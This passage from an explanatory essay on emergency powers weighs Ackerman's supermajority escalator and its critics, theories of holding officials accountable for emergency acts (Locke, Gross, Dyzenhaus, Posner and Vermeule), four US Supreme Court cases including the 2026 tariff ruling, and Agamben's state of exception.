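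More than forty national emergencies were in force when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and he declared several more that year, bringing the total close to fifty. Most concern sanctions on foreign governments, groups and individuals. They show how rarely an emergency ends when nobody has to vote to continue it, though they do not put Americans under anything like martial law.

If every member votes, a president can keep an emergency going under the Act with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives. Under the escalator, the president would eventually need 80 senators and 348 representatives.

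Trump's first border emergency makes a useful test. Congress had refused him most of the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, and on 15 February 2019 he declared an emergency to obtain it from military construction funds. Both houses voted to end the emergency, and it continued anyway:

| Date in 2019 | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | House, to end the emergency | 245–182, passed |
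| 14 March | Senate, to end the emergency | 59–41, passed |
| 15 March | None | Trump vetoed the resolution |
| 26 March | House, to override the veto | 248–181, failed by 38 votes |

Congress passed a second resolution in September, by 54 to 41 in the Senate and 236 to 174 in the House, and Trump vetoed it too. Joe Biden ended the emergency on 20 January 2021. While Trump was still threatening the first veto, the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argued that Congress's control over spending should not depend on its ability to override a veto.

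Ackerman's plan would not have allowed this emergency to begin, since there had been no terrorist attack. His voting rule alone would have ended it quickly. Congress was about to take a week's recess, so Trump could have acted alone for two weeks at most, until 1 March. He would then have needed a majority in both houses, and only 182 of the 427 representatives who voted on 26 February sided with him. Some Republicans may have felt free to oppose him because they knew he would veto the resolution. But he would have had to win over 32 members of the House and about ten senators, which seems unlikely in two weeks.

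But the escalator would not have stopped all construction. The administration planned to redirect about $6.7 billion, of which only $3.6 billion depended on the emergency. The rest came from drug-control and asset-forfeiture funds, which it claimed it could use under ordinary statutes.

### Is reassurance the right aim?

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), the constitutional lawyers Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge criticize Ackerman's plan, starting with its purpose. They argue that a responsible government should try first to prevent attacks and protect freedom, and only then worry about how safe people feel. Public alarm is sometimes justified, and a government that calms people with mass arrests is under less pressure to do duller and more useful work, such as translating and comparing intelligence reports. That work requires modest permanent powers rather than the sweeping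 powers Ackerman would grant for a few months.

Ackerman replies that after a huge attack people cannot adjust their fear to the risk, because nobody knows how large it is. They panic, and politicians exploit the panic. This is a fair answer to the claim that alarm is useful, but it doesn't show that detentions would calm anyone. Tribe and Gudridge suspect that a declaration of emergency might frighten people more, or that people would stop taking declarations seriously after a few false alarms. They admit that neither side offers evidence about this.

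Tribe and Gudridge noted that in the years after September 2001, terrorists had mostly struck several targets at once or waited a long time between attacks, so a few months of detention seemed irrelevant. But on 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, and four months later surviving members of the same network killed 32 more in Brussels. This is close to the pattern Ackerman feared. However, the Brussels attack happened while France was under a state of emergency and police in both countries were hunting for the network, so extra powers do not guarantee that a second attack will be prevented.

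The French emergency, which lasted almost two years, also shows a weakness in the escalator itself. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6 and another, after a lorry attack in Nice in July 2016, by 489 to 26. Both votes would have passed an 80 percent test. Far fewer deputies voted on other extensions. In February 2016, 212 voted in favour and 31 against, which is 87 percent of the votes cast but only 37 percent of the Assembly. Ackerman's examples assume that everyone votes, so they do not settle which percentage should count. South Africa's rule counts all members, which makes it harder to renew an emergency when many legislators are absent.

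Tribe and Gudridge also doubt that requiring large majorities makes legislators more careful. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who found that people who mostly agree tend to become more extreme as they talk, and that doubters often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Repeated votes with rising thresholds might therefore lead doubters to join the majority. Ackerman answers that Sunstein's experiments dealt with jurors, who are new to making decisions in groups, while politicians hear competing arguments all day. He adds that nobody worries about the two-thirds rule for overriding a veto, as Americans should if high thresholds made legislators rush to join the majority.

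Ackerman's better evidence comes from the American Civil Liberties Union, which scored members of Congress in 2001 and 2002 on how often they supported its position. In the House, 115 of the 435 members did so on at least four-fifths of the issues. That is more than the 88 needed to prevent an 80 percent majority, although supporting civil liberties in general is easier than voting to end an emergency while people are still afraid.

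The plan's time limits look less strict to someone living under them. If attacks come every five years and each emergency lasts six months, the country spends a tenth of its time in a state of emergency. Tribe and Gudridge also expect politicians to declare emergencies too readily. They imagine an attack on a shopping mall that kills a dozen people, and ask which politician would tell the victims' families that it was not serious enough. Ackerman relies on the legislature to rebuke a president who declares an emergency without good cause, but after such an attack legislators would be under the same pressure as the president.

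#### What happens to rights in the meantime

Tribe and Gudridge object most to setting ordinary constitutional law aside at all. American judges have developed a large body of reasoning about why people have their rights. Tribe and Gudridge argue that without it, a judge would struggle to decide whether depriving a detainee of sleep counts as torture. Even free speech gets a strange justification, because Ackerman defends it partly on the ground that a censored opposition might vote to end the emergency too soon.

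Ackerman has a reasonable reply to part of this. He argues that if judges pretend the normal rules still apply, they will bend those rules for the government, and the bent rules will remain after the crisis. He would rather they say openly that they are applying a lower, temporary standard. He points out that the Supreme Court began to undo its harsh anti-Communist rulings only in 1957, after Senator Joseph McCarthy had fallen from power. But his reply does not help the judge in the sleep deprivation case, who still needs some way to decide what counts as torture. The obvious remedy is to let judges use ordinary case law to interpret the rights that survive, and nothing in the escalator prevents this.

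David Cole, another law professor who responded to Ackerman, thought it immoral to lock people up on slight suspicion. Ackerman answered with a hypothetical in which a virus escapes from a government laboratory in New Mexico. Each of the neighbours is probably healthy, but no test can detect the infection for sixty days, and one carrier could start an epidemic. He argued that if the state may quarantine the neighbours, provided it treats them decently and pays them for their losses, it may detain people who are probably not terrorists on the same terms.

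The comparison works better for the duty to compensate than for detention. Anyone can check who lives near a laboratory, but a list of terrorist suspects depends on the judgement, and sometimes the prejudice, of the officials who compile it. Ackerman admits that the public will pity the neighbours and hate the suspects, which makes abuse much more likely in the second case. He treats this as a problem of institutional design rather than morality, but a government that cannot solve it should probably not have the power to detain.

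### Whether a majority can simply go around it

In *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006), Adrian Vermeule responds to the book in which Ackerman developed his plan. He argues that Ackerman's own diagnosis of the problem rules out his solution.

Ackerman's own essays offer ample material for this charge. He writes that Congress will rally to the president after an attack, that politicians win applause by dismissing civil libertarians, and that a president can always find clever lawyers to stretch a legal text. It is unclear why politicians who behave like this would pass a statute that restrains them, or keep it when it starts to matter.

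Ackerman had already given most of his answer in 2004. He wants Congress to pass the statute during a calm period, before the next attack. This is plausible, since Congress passed the National Emergencies Act after the Watergate scandal. Keeping the statute is harder, because it has to survive the panic it was written for. The escalator has an advantage over Rossiter's simple majority here, because from about the sixth month it requires only slightly more than a fifth of legislators to stay calm, rather than most of them.

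That advantage disappears if the majority can change the rules. Ackerman does not expect the United States to amend its Constitution, so his escalator would be an ordinary statute, which an ordinary majority could repeal. In his example, extending the emergency requires four-fifths of the Senate, but the vote is 75 to 25 and the emergency lapses. The angry majority then proposes to abolish the whole framework, which takes only 51 votes. Ackerman thinks some senators who would vote for two more months would hesitate to destroy a safeguard that Congress had adopted in calmer times. If they went ahead, the repeal would be a clear signal to the Supreme Court to look more closely at whatever they did next.

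Congress could try to prevent this by requiring a supermajority for repeal as well. Vermeule and Eric Posner had argued that the Constitution allows Congress to entrench a statute in this way. Ackerman noted that their theory would solve his problem, but he rejected it as implausible.

A majority could also keep the escalator but pass permanent laws that give the government similar powers. This is a more serious objection than repeal, because no single dramatic vote would alert the public. Ackerman concedes that Congress might pass such "supplementary" laws. Congress later made temporary powers permanent when it renewed the USA PATRIOT Act. Parts of the Act were set to expire at the end of 2005, and Ackerman had hoped that Congress would then move some of its powers into an emergency-only statute. Instead, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen expiring provisions permanent. The House approved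 the change by 251 votes to 174, or 59 percent, just short of the 60 percent that the escalator requires for the first extension after the initial approval.

Presidents may be able to avoid the escalator by relying on existing law. A critic in The New York Review of Books called the plan "little more than a flawed preventive detention law" and pointed out that officials could still use other legal authorities. Ackerman agrees that the escalator is useless if a president has stronger powers elsewhere. He would have Congress repeal enough existing law to leave the president with significantly less power outside a declared emergency than during one. This would be demanding, because Congress would have to find and cut back the overlapping statutes, and future legislatures would have to avoid replacing them.

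South Africa's government had an alternative to a state of emergency in 2020 and used it. It imposed a COVID-19 lockdown, and later a curfew, under a disaster management statute. This gave it less power, because the statute did not let it suspend constitutional rights. But a minister could extend the state of disaster a month at a time, and did so for two years. Renewing a state of emergency after the first few months would have required 240 of the 400 votes in the National Assembly, where the governing party held 230 seats.

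## How officials answer for emergency acts

Even when an emergency ends on time, people still have to decide what should happen to the officials who ran it. Some will have detained the wrong people, and others will have broken the law to deal with a real danger. Rossiter wanted both groups held responsible, but expected judges to excuse them almost every time. Later writers disagree about who should judge them. Oren Gross, who builds on John Locke, would leave that to the public afterward. David Dyzenhaus wants judges and other reviewers to hold officials to the law during the emergency. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule expect law to do little to restrain officials at either stage, and think a president holds back mainly because he needs public support.

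### Locke's prerogative

In his *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke gives two reasons why the executive needs prerogative, the power to act for the public good without the law or against it. A legislature cannot foresee everything, and it may be too slow to deal with the unforeseen. Feldman's *Schmitt, Locke, and the Limits of Liberalism* lists Locke's examples. An official may pull down a man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading. A ruler may pardon a convict, summon or dismiss the legislature, or redraw electoral districts that have lost their inhabitants. Only the fire is plainly an emergency, so prerogative is wider than emergency power.

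Locke judges each use of prerogative by its purpose. A ruler who breaks the law for the public good has acted rightly, and one who does it for his own advantage is a tyrant. The people decide which he is, but Locke gives them no court or vote to decide it. If they think he has abused his power, they can only "appeal to Heaven", which in practice means revolt.

Gross finds Locke's account too trusting. Locke assumes that the people have agreed in advance to any use of prerogative that serves them, so a well-meaning ruler need not ask for their approval afterwards. Revolution is also far too drastic a remedy for most abuses. Locke himself points to another danger when he repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes have been the most dangerous to liberty, because worse rulers later cite them as precedents.

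Scholars disagree about whether Lockean prerogative belongs to the constitution. Some compare it to Schmitt's commissarial dictatorship, since its purpose is to preserve the existing order. Others think it is older than any constitution and survives because every constitution is incomplete. Feldman argues that neither reading gives enough weight to the people's judgement. Schmitt's sovereign dictator claims to embody the people, which leaves them no separate position from which to condemn him, whereas Locke's ruler makes no such claim and his subjects can always decide that he was wrong.

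### Breaking the law openly

Gross wants a way for the public to make that decision without a revolution. He illustrates his model of extra-legal measures with a hypothetical case. The police are holding a woman who has planted a bomb in a busy shopping mall, and they are certain that only torture will make her reveal where it is. Gross thinks they will torture her whatever the law is. Afterwards they will probably deny it, call it something milder, or plead that necessity made it legal. They might even ask a judge for a torture warrant beforehand. These responses either hide what happened or turn the ban on torture into a rule with exceptions.

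In Gross's model the ban stays absolute. An officer who tortures the suspect breaks the law and has to say so publicly. The public then decides what to do about her, either directly or through its representatives:

- It can reject what she did. She may have to resign, pay damages or stand trial.
- It can excuse her. A prosecutor may decline to bring charges, a jury may refuse to convict, or the executive may pardon her.
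- It can ratify what she did. The legislature may pass an indemnity act, which protects officials from lawsuits or prosecution, or voters may re-elect a leader who ordered the torture and campaigned openly on it.

If the public does nothing, the officer remains liable. Ratification need not make the torture legal, and the victim may still receive compensation.

The model depends on separating two questions that Gross takes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The "obvious question" is what to do, and the "tragic question" is whether any available choice is free of serious wrongdoing. Locke holds that a ruler who gets the first question right has nothing more to answer for, whereas Gross holds that the officer may have saved thousands of lives and still have done something she must account for.

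Political realists do not ask the tragic question. *Models of extra-legality* (Gross and Ní Aoláin, 2006) gives the example of Dean Acheson, a former American secretary of state, who said of the 1962 naval quarantine of Cuba that "law simply does not deal with such questions of ultimate power". If he was right, an official who broke the law in such a crisis would have nothing to confess.

The early United States supplies most of Gross's precedents. In 1799 Captain George Little of the US Navy seized the *Flying Fish*, a ship under the Danish flag that was sailing from a French port. Congress had authorised the seizure of ships going to French ports, but President John Adams's orders also covered ships coming from them. The Supreme Court ruled in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) that the president's order could not make the seizure lawful, and Little had to pay damages even though he had acted in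 good faith. Congress separately decided to reimburse him in 1807. His case illustrates only the second half of Gross's model, because he had obeyed an order and had not openly chosen to break the law.

In 1807, after a British warship attacked the American frigate *Chesapeake*, Thomas Jefferson bought munitions with money that Congress had not appropriated, then told Congress and asked for its approval. He was less open about the Louisiana Purchase of 1803. He admitted in a private letter, but not in public, that it went beyond the Constitution.

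Approval can also take a long time. In 1815 General Andrew Jackson ignored a writ of habeas corpus in New Orleans and imprisoned the judge who had issued it. He paid a $1,000 fine himself, and Congress refunded it twenty-nine years later.

### Lincoln and the indemnity act of 1863

Lincoln told Congress on 4 July 1861 that he had taken his emergency measures, "whether strictly legal or not", in response to popular demand and public necessity, and that he trusted Congress to ratify them. On 6 August Congress approved what he had done with the armed forces and the militia. On this account, Lincoln followed Gross's steps quite closely, since he acted beyond his powers, told the people's representatives and received their approval.

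But Lincoln also gave another account. In 1864 he wrote that otherwise unconstitutional measures "might become lawful, by becoming indispensable" to preserving the Constitution. If necessity makes an act lawful, Congress does not need to ratify it. Gross concedes that this second argument has been more influential. Later presidents have usually claimed that the Constitution already gave them the power they needed, which spares them from admitting that they broke the law.

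In March 1863 Congress passed a statute that authorised Lincoln to suspend habeas corpus and made a presidential order a defence against any lawsuit or prosecution over an arrest. It also gave people only two years to sue. Lambdin Milligan, whose military trial the Supreme Court had ruled unlawful in 1866, later sued the officers responsible. In 1871 a jury found in his favour but awarded him only five dollars, largely because the time limit excluded most of his imprisonment.

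An indemnity act like this is a poor substitute for the judgement Gross wants, in which the public explicitly approves a particular act after the event. Congress protected every officer at once, in the middle of the war, covering even orders that Lincoln had not yet given. An officer who knew about the statute had little reason to worry about the public's judgement.

A legislature may also excuse officials for harming people it doesn't represent. In March 1960 South African police killed 69 people at Sharpeville who were protesting against the laws that made black South Africans carry passes. The next year Parliament, which black South Africans had no vote in electing, passed an act that retroactively protected the police and other officials from lawsuits over their conduct in that period.

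### Would open lawlessness spread?

Ackerman objects that lawlessness, "once publicly embraced, may escalate uncontrollably". He has in mind the weeks after a terrorist attack, when the public is panicking. Officials praised for breaking the law have a reason to keep people frightened and make arbitrary rule permanent. Ackerman also refuses to rely on approval after the event, and prefers the repeated votes that his escalator requires.

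Gross anticipated this worry in his 2003 article. In a country with a long constitutional tradition, he argues, most officials will be uneasy about breaking the law. An official who knows she must later defend herself in public will prefer measures she can defend. She also cannot be sure people will agree with her, and her risk grows with the seriousness of the violation. Under a system that bends the law to fit each crisis, a clever lawyer can remove this risk in advance.

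Gross admits that his model puts no limit on what the public may ratify. He relies on Judge Learned Hand's view that no constitution or court can save liberty once it has died in people's hearts. No other theory would protect such a public either, but this reply does not fully answer Ackerman's fear that officials will frighten people into caring less about liberty.

Gross's answer works well for a police officer whom someone else can prosecute. It works less well for a president, who controls federal prosecutors and can insist that the crisis is not over. Since Gross wrote, the Supreme Court has also made it harder to hold officials legally accountable. He cited damages suits against individual federal officials for violating constitutional rights, though he conceded that few succeed and that the government usually pays. In 2017 the Court refused to let immigrants detained after September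 2001 bring such a suit against senior officials over the detention policy. In *Trump v. United States* (2024) it gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts. An American president now has much less reason to fear legal punishment, although he can still lose office.

Getting officials to confess is harder still. Bradley (2013), in *Emergency Power and Two-Tiered Legality*, notes that the approach may be unrealistic if it depends on officials admitting that they acted illegally. The American torture of terrorist suspects after 2001 supports him. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers wrote secret memos concluding that the CIA's methods, including waterboarding, were legal. The Obama administration published several of the memos in 2009, but promised not to prosecute interrogators who had relied on them in good faith. No senior official admitted to breaking the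 law, so the public never had a confession to judge. Gross had predicted that officials would behave like this. Under his model they should confess instead, but it gives them little reason to do so.

The law professor Mark Tushnet also places emergency powers outside the constitution, but puts more weight on the attitude of the people who use them. In a passage that Bradley quotes, he argues that decision makers will then understand "that they should regret" having to use such powers. Richard Fallon, another law professor, wants to preserve this regret while keeping emergency acts within the law. He proposes a second set of legal rules for extreme cases, under which an act can be lawful and still count as a lesser evil.

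Bradley doubts that regret of this kind is common. Lincoln and Roosevelt may have regretted the circumstances, but he sees little sign that they regretted the legal basis for their actions. Few people think that the state should never conduct surveillance or seize private property, so an official who does either in an emergency breaks no absolute ban. Torture is different, and Bradley thinks that leaving it wholly outside the law may do more to make officials regret it than Fallon's second tier would. If he is right, Gross's model suits a few absolute prohibitions but offers much less guidance on ordinary emergency measures.

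### Keeping emergency acts within the law

Dyzenhaus thinks Gross gives up on law too early. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that officials who claim legal authority over people owe them a justification. Officials must be able to show that the law, read in light of principles such as fairness, reasonableness and equality, permits what they are doing, and they must give the people affected a real chance to answer. An emergency may justify unusual measures, but this duty remains because officials still claim legal authority.

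Dyzenhaus bases his objection to legal black holes and grey holes on this duty. In 2003 the British judge Johan Steyn used the term "legal black hole" for the American prison at Guantánamo Bay, where the government was holding foreign prisoners and denying that any court could hear their cases. In a grey hole, the prisoner gets a hearing, but the judges accept almost anything the government tells them. Dyzenhaus considers grey holes more harmful because the government can claim that a court has approved the detention when nobody has really tested it.

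In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), British judges declined to enforce a legal limit on a minister's emergency power. A wartime regulation let the home secretary detain a person if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that the person had hostile associations. Robert Liversidge, a detainee, asked what the cause was. Most of the judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the minister only had to think he had reasonable cause. Lord Atkin, the sole dissenter, thought the word "reasonable" obliged the minister to show a court some grounds. He accepted that the minister could detain people without trial, but he wanted judges to enforce the limit in the regulation. Dyzenhaus treats his dissent as a model.

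Judges often say that they are poorly equipped to assess secret intelligence. Dyzenhaus answers that a state can create reviewing bodies that are better equipped. He discusses Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal set up in 1997 to hear appeals against deportation on national security grounds. It can examine secret evidence, which a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate challenges on the suspect's behalf. The advocate generally cannot discuss the evidence with the suspect after seeing it, which makes it hard to rebut, but someone outside the government still examines and contests it.

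Court review can change emergency policy, but slowly. After the September 2001 attacks, Britain began to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely without trial. In December 2004 the House of Lords ruled by eight to one that this violated human rights law. Most of the judges accepted the government's claim that there was an emergency, but they saw no good reason to lock up foreign suspects and leave equally dangerous British ones free. The court could not strike down the statute, but in March 2005 Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and applied to citizens too. By then some of the men had been detained for more than three years.

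Dyzenhaus's approach is limited when a legislature deliberately creates a legal black hole, an area in which the law does not constrain officials. In a system like Britain's, judges may be unable to remove it. He would have them say plainly that the statute departs from the rule of law, so that the government cannot claim their approval, but any remedy would then have to come from outside the courts.

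### Leaving it to politics

Posner and Vermeule doubt that judges will do even this much in an emergency. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that judges know less than the executive about a new threat and cannot quickly learn more. If judges block a measure and an attack follows, people will blame them. Judges therefore defer, and Posner and Vermeule think they should. Governments make mistakes in a crisis, but judges with worse information have no obvious way of correcting them.

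Vermeule replies directly to Dyzenhaus in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009). He examines the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how American courts review federal agencies. The Act contains black holes, such as an exemption for military authority exercised in the field in wartime. It also contains elastic terms, which let judges set aside "arbitrary" decisions and let agencies skip public consultation for "good cause". Judges can apply these terms strictly in quiet times and loosely in a crisis. Vermeule thinks lawmakers cannot do without them, because nobody knows in advance how much care an unforeseen emergency will allow. He concludes that grey holes are unavoidable and that Dyzenhaus is asking for something no modern state could achieve.

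This argument is persuasive about elastic terms but less so about grey holes. Judges will probably demand less of the government in a crisis, but they can allow it more time and give it the benefit of some doubts while still insisting on seeing evidence. Dyzenhaus's position also has a difficulty, because he does not say exactly when reasonable deference becomes a grey hole.

In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), Posner and Vermeule argue that it is mainly elections and public opinion, rather than the law, that keep American presidents from behaving like dictators. Voters cannot easily tell whether a president who asks for more power is responding to a danger or exploiting it, and a president whom nobody trusts will find it hard to get cooperation from Congress, his party or the public. A well-meaning president therefore has a reason to prove his good faith, for example by appointing opponents,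 publishing information or promising to follow independent advice. In 1940 Roosevelt put two prominent Republicans in charge of the army and the navy.

Critics reply that law and politics are hard to separate. A president fears the next election partly because legal rules fix its date and do not let him cancel it. A court ruling can influence politics because citizens with no access to secret intelligence can still understand that a president has disobeyed a judge. *The Bound Executive*, a 2021 study of governments during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that courts and legislatures checked the executive in many countries. A defender of Posner and Vermeule could answer that a pandemic lasts long enough for judges to become willing to challenge the executive again, and that the first days of a war are a harder test of those checks.

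The American bombing of Libya in 2011 offers some evidence for both sides, because Barack Obama evidently thought he needed a legal argument for it but also found lawyers who would supply one. Bradley describes how the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president on the law, concluded that Obama could begin the operation without asking Congress, but acknowledged that he might need approval for a long campaign that put American troops at serious risk. When the bombing continued, other administration lawyers argued that it did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, a statute that requires a president to end unauthorised hostilities after about sixty days.

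### Four American cases

The Supreme Court has ruled on many emergency measures, and four well-known cases produced quite different results.

| Case | Measure | Time from measure to ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Korematsu* (1944) | Exclusion of Japanese Americans from the Pacific coast | About two and a half years | Government won, 6–3 |
| *Youngstown* (1952) | Seizure of steel mills | Eight weeks | Government lost, 6–3 |
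| *Hamdi* (2004) | Detention of a citizen without charge | About two and a half years | Detention allowed, but with a hearing |
| *Learning Resources* (2026) | Tariffs on imports | About a year | Government lost, 6–3 |

#### Korematsu

Fred Korematsu, an American citizen, stayed in his home town in California in 1942 after the army had ordered people of Japanese descent to leave. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and largely accepted the army's word that the order was necessary. The case fits well with Posner and Vermeule's claim that courts defer to the executive in emergencies.

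Justice Robert Jackson's dissent is closer to Gross's view. Jackson did not expect the army to follow the Constitution in every wartime operation, but he did not want judges to distort the Constitution to approve what the army did. He argued that an unconstitutional military order would probably end with the emergency, but a ruling that approved it would remain "like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use.

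Bradley thinks Jackson turned out to be wrong, because no president would now be comfortable citing *Korematsu*. He adds that no president since Lincoln has tried to suspend habeas corpus on his own. Chief Justice John Roberts confirmed part of this in 2018, when he wrote that *Korematsu* "was gravely wrong the day it was decided". But he wrote it in a ruling that deferred to the government and upheld, by five votes to four, Donald Trump's ban on most travel from several mainly Muslim countries. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of repeating the logic of *Korematsu*.

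The case also counts against relying on elections, because public opinion may stop a president from abusing most of the public and still encourage him to abuse a few. By the spring of 1944 the War Department no longer thought that military necessity justified the exclusion, but a federal commission in the 1980s found that the Roosevelt administration waited until after the November election to end it. Most of the people in the camps were citizens, but they were a small and unpopular minority, and releasing them might have lost Roosevelt votes.

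#### Youngstown

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorised this, and Congress had considered and rejected a similar power five years earlier. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. He returned the mills the same day, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

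Jackson voted with the majority this time. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved his action and weakest when he acts against its will. He also warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

Posner and Vermeule can point out that the judges took little risk, because Truman was very unpopular and the war was far away. That may explain the ruling, but it less easily explains why Truman obeyed at once. Perhaps defiance would have lost him more support than a steel strike. If so, it was because the public expected presidents to obey the Court, and the ruling changed what he could do without losing too much support.

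#### Hamdi

Afghan forces allied with the United States captured Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen, in Afghanistan in 2001. The American military held him without charge as an enemy combatant. The government argued that a short statement by a Defense Department official was enough to justify his detention. Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices disagreed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of them, held that Congress had authorised the detention of enemy fighters, but that a citizen must be able to learn the reasons and dispute them before a neutral decision maker.

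O'Connor also said the hearing could rely on second-hand evidence, could begin by presuming the government's evidence correct, and might be conducted by a military tribunal. This comes close to a grey hole by Dyzenhaus's definition. Hamdi never had the hearing, because the government released him to Saudi Arabia in October 2004 on condition that he give up his citizenship.

The ruling still set one firm limit, since all nine justices, according to Bradley, seemed to assume that only Congress can suspend habeas corpus. He thinks George W. Bush would probably have lost in court if he had tried to suspend it without Congress, as Lincoln did in 1861.

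#### The tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat after declaring a national emergency. Among other things, he may "regulate" imports. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and America's trade deficits, and used the act to impose tariffs. He set them at 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. For a time, the total rate on most Chinese goods was 145 percent.

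On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. Roberts wrote for the majority that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The act lists nine things a president may do to imports and exports, and taxing them is not one of the nine. The government could not name any other statute in which the power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. Reading "regulate" that way would also make the act partly unconstitutional, because the act covers exports and the Constitution forbids taxes on them.

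The six justices disagreed about how to reach this result. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. Only these three said the doctrine applies in full to emergency powers, rejecting the exception the government wanted for emergency statutes and quoting Robert Jackson's warning from *Youngstown*. Elena Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

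The ruling is awkward for Posner and Vermeule. The tariffs were central to Trump's economic policy, and he had appointed two of the six justices who voted against him. By the government's own account, trillions of dollars were at stake. Posner and Vermeule could reply that the tariffs were unpopular, and that a decades-old trade deficit is not the kind of emergency that frightens judges. But the ruling also falls short of what Dyzenhaus would want. The government maintained that no court could review the declaration of an emergency, and the Supreme Court limited what the president may do with emergency powers without settling that question.

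Trump complied with the ruling and rescinded the emergency tariffs, but according to McDermott's *SCOTUS decision on IEEPA tariffs* (2026), he promised within hours to bring them back under other laws. He imposed a 10 percent tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, effective 24 February. Unlike the emergency power he had used before, Section 122 limits tariffs to 15 percent and 150 days.

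On 7 May a divided panel of the Court of International Trade ruled the new tariff unlawful too, as Greenberg Traurig's *US Tariff Update* (2026) reports. But the panel gave relief only to the importers that had sued and won, and Morgan Lewis' *Trade Court Limits Scope of Section 122 Tariff Relief* (2026) adds that an appeals court then put the ruling on hold. Other importers had to keep paying in the meantime. A tariff limited to 150 days can raise most of its revenue before the courts reach a final ruling.

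Refunds of the emergency tariffs have also led to litigation. A trade judge ordered the government to repay every importer, including those that had never sued. In August, government lawyers argued that he had exceeded his authority (ABC News, *Government fights trade judge’s order for tariff refunds to all importers*, 2026). The government has still repaid businesses more than $100 billion (CBS News, *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs struck down*, 2026). In November, the importers' lawyers asked for automatic refunds to everyone eligible. *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) values these refunds at $166 billion.

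The refunds come from the Treasury, and ultimately from taxpayers. Captain Little had to pay for his unlawful seizure himself and then hope Congress would reimburse him. The officials who designed and collected the tariffs have not had to take that risk.

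## Agamben's argument that the exception cannot be contained

In *State of Exception* (2003, English edition 2005), Giorgio Agamben argues that governments now suspend law as an ordinary technique of governing. Most theories of emergency power instead treat an emergency as temporary. Officials take extra powers until the danger passes, then ordinary law returns and somebody judges what they did. If Agamben is right, time limits and rules requiring increasingly large majorities to extend emergency powers are meant to preserve a distinction between emergency and normal life that has largely disappeared.

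### How the emergency became routine

Agamben traces the modern state of exception to the French Revolution, not to absolute monarchy. A 1791 decree established the military state of siege. By 1811, further laws and a decree by Napoleon had added a "fictitious" or political state of siege, which the government could declare even when no enemy was besieging the city.

France stayed in a state of siege from August 1914 to October 1919, eleven months after the fighting stopped. Parliament sat again from January 1915, but many of its laws handed its own powers to the cabinet. After the war, governments asked for similar powers to defend the currency. Pierre Laval's government issued more than five hundred decrees in 1935. The left-wing opposition under Léon Blum attacked this practice as "fascist", but after winning office, it asked for full powers itself in 1937. *Legalizing Lawlessness* (Humphreys,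 2006), a review essay, picks out an American parallel from Agamben's book. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt said he would ask Congress for power "to wage war against the emergency" of the Depression.

These cases show that emergency powers spread from war to economic policy, but they don't show that nobody could end or refuse those powers. The state of siege ended, a French law of 1924 limited the government's special financial powers to four months, and Parliament refused Blum's request for such powers.

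Agamben counts more than 250 uses of Article 48 in Germany and draws the stronger conclusion that constitutional dictatorship "leads inevitably" to a totalitarian regime. He also notes a relative pause between 1925 and 1929, which is hard to reconcile with "inevitably", and Rossiter's British and American cases did not end in totalitarianism. Agamben wrongly writes that the Reichstag, dissolved in June 1932, did not meet again until the Nazis came to power. A newly elected Reichstag met that September and voted by 512 to 42 against Papen's government, although Papen already had an order to dissolve it and stayed in office.

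Humphreys agrees that the claim of a permanent exception since the First World War lacks evidence, but he thinks disputes about individual countries miss Agamben's larger point. He notes that about 30 countries were in some form of emergency in 1978 and 70 in 1986. France later provided better support for Agamben, when the emergency that followed the Paris attacks ended only after Parliament had put milder versions of several emergency powers into permanent law.

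### Neither inside the law nor outside it

Agamben sorts earlier jurists into two groups. One group, in which he includes Rossiter, treats emergency power as part of the law because it considers necessity itself a source of law. The other treats emergency power as a political fact that a constitution can only acknowledge.

Agamben rejects both the view that the suspension of law is simply part of the law and the view that it is simply outside it. The first implies that the law authorises a situation in which it does not apply. The second makes it hard to explain why governments announce the suspension by decree, cite an article of the constitution and demand the obedience that people owe to law. He concludes that the exception is a "zone of indifference" in which the inside and outside of the law blur.

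He explains this with the phrase "force of law", which lawyers use for decrees that are not statutes but bind people as statutes do. In a state of exception, Agamben argues, a valid rule stays on the books but has no effect, while orders that are not law compel people as if they were. He calls this a "force of law without law". Nazi Germany fits this description closely. The regime never repealed the Weimar constitution, but the Reichstag fire decree of 1933 kept its basic rights suspended. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, repeatedly said that the Führer's words had the force of law.

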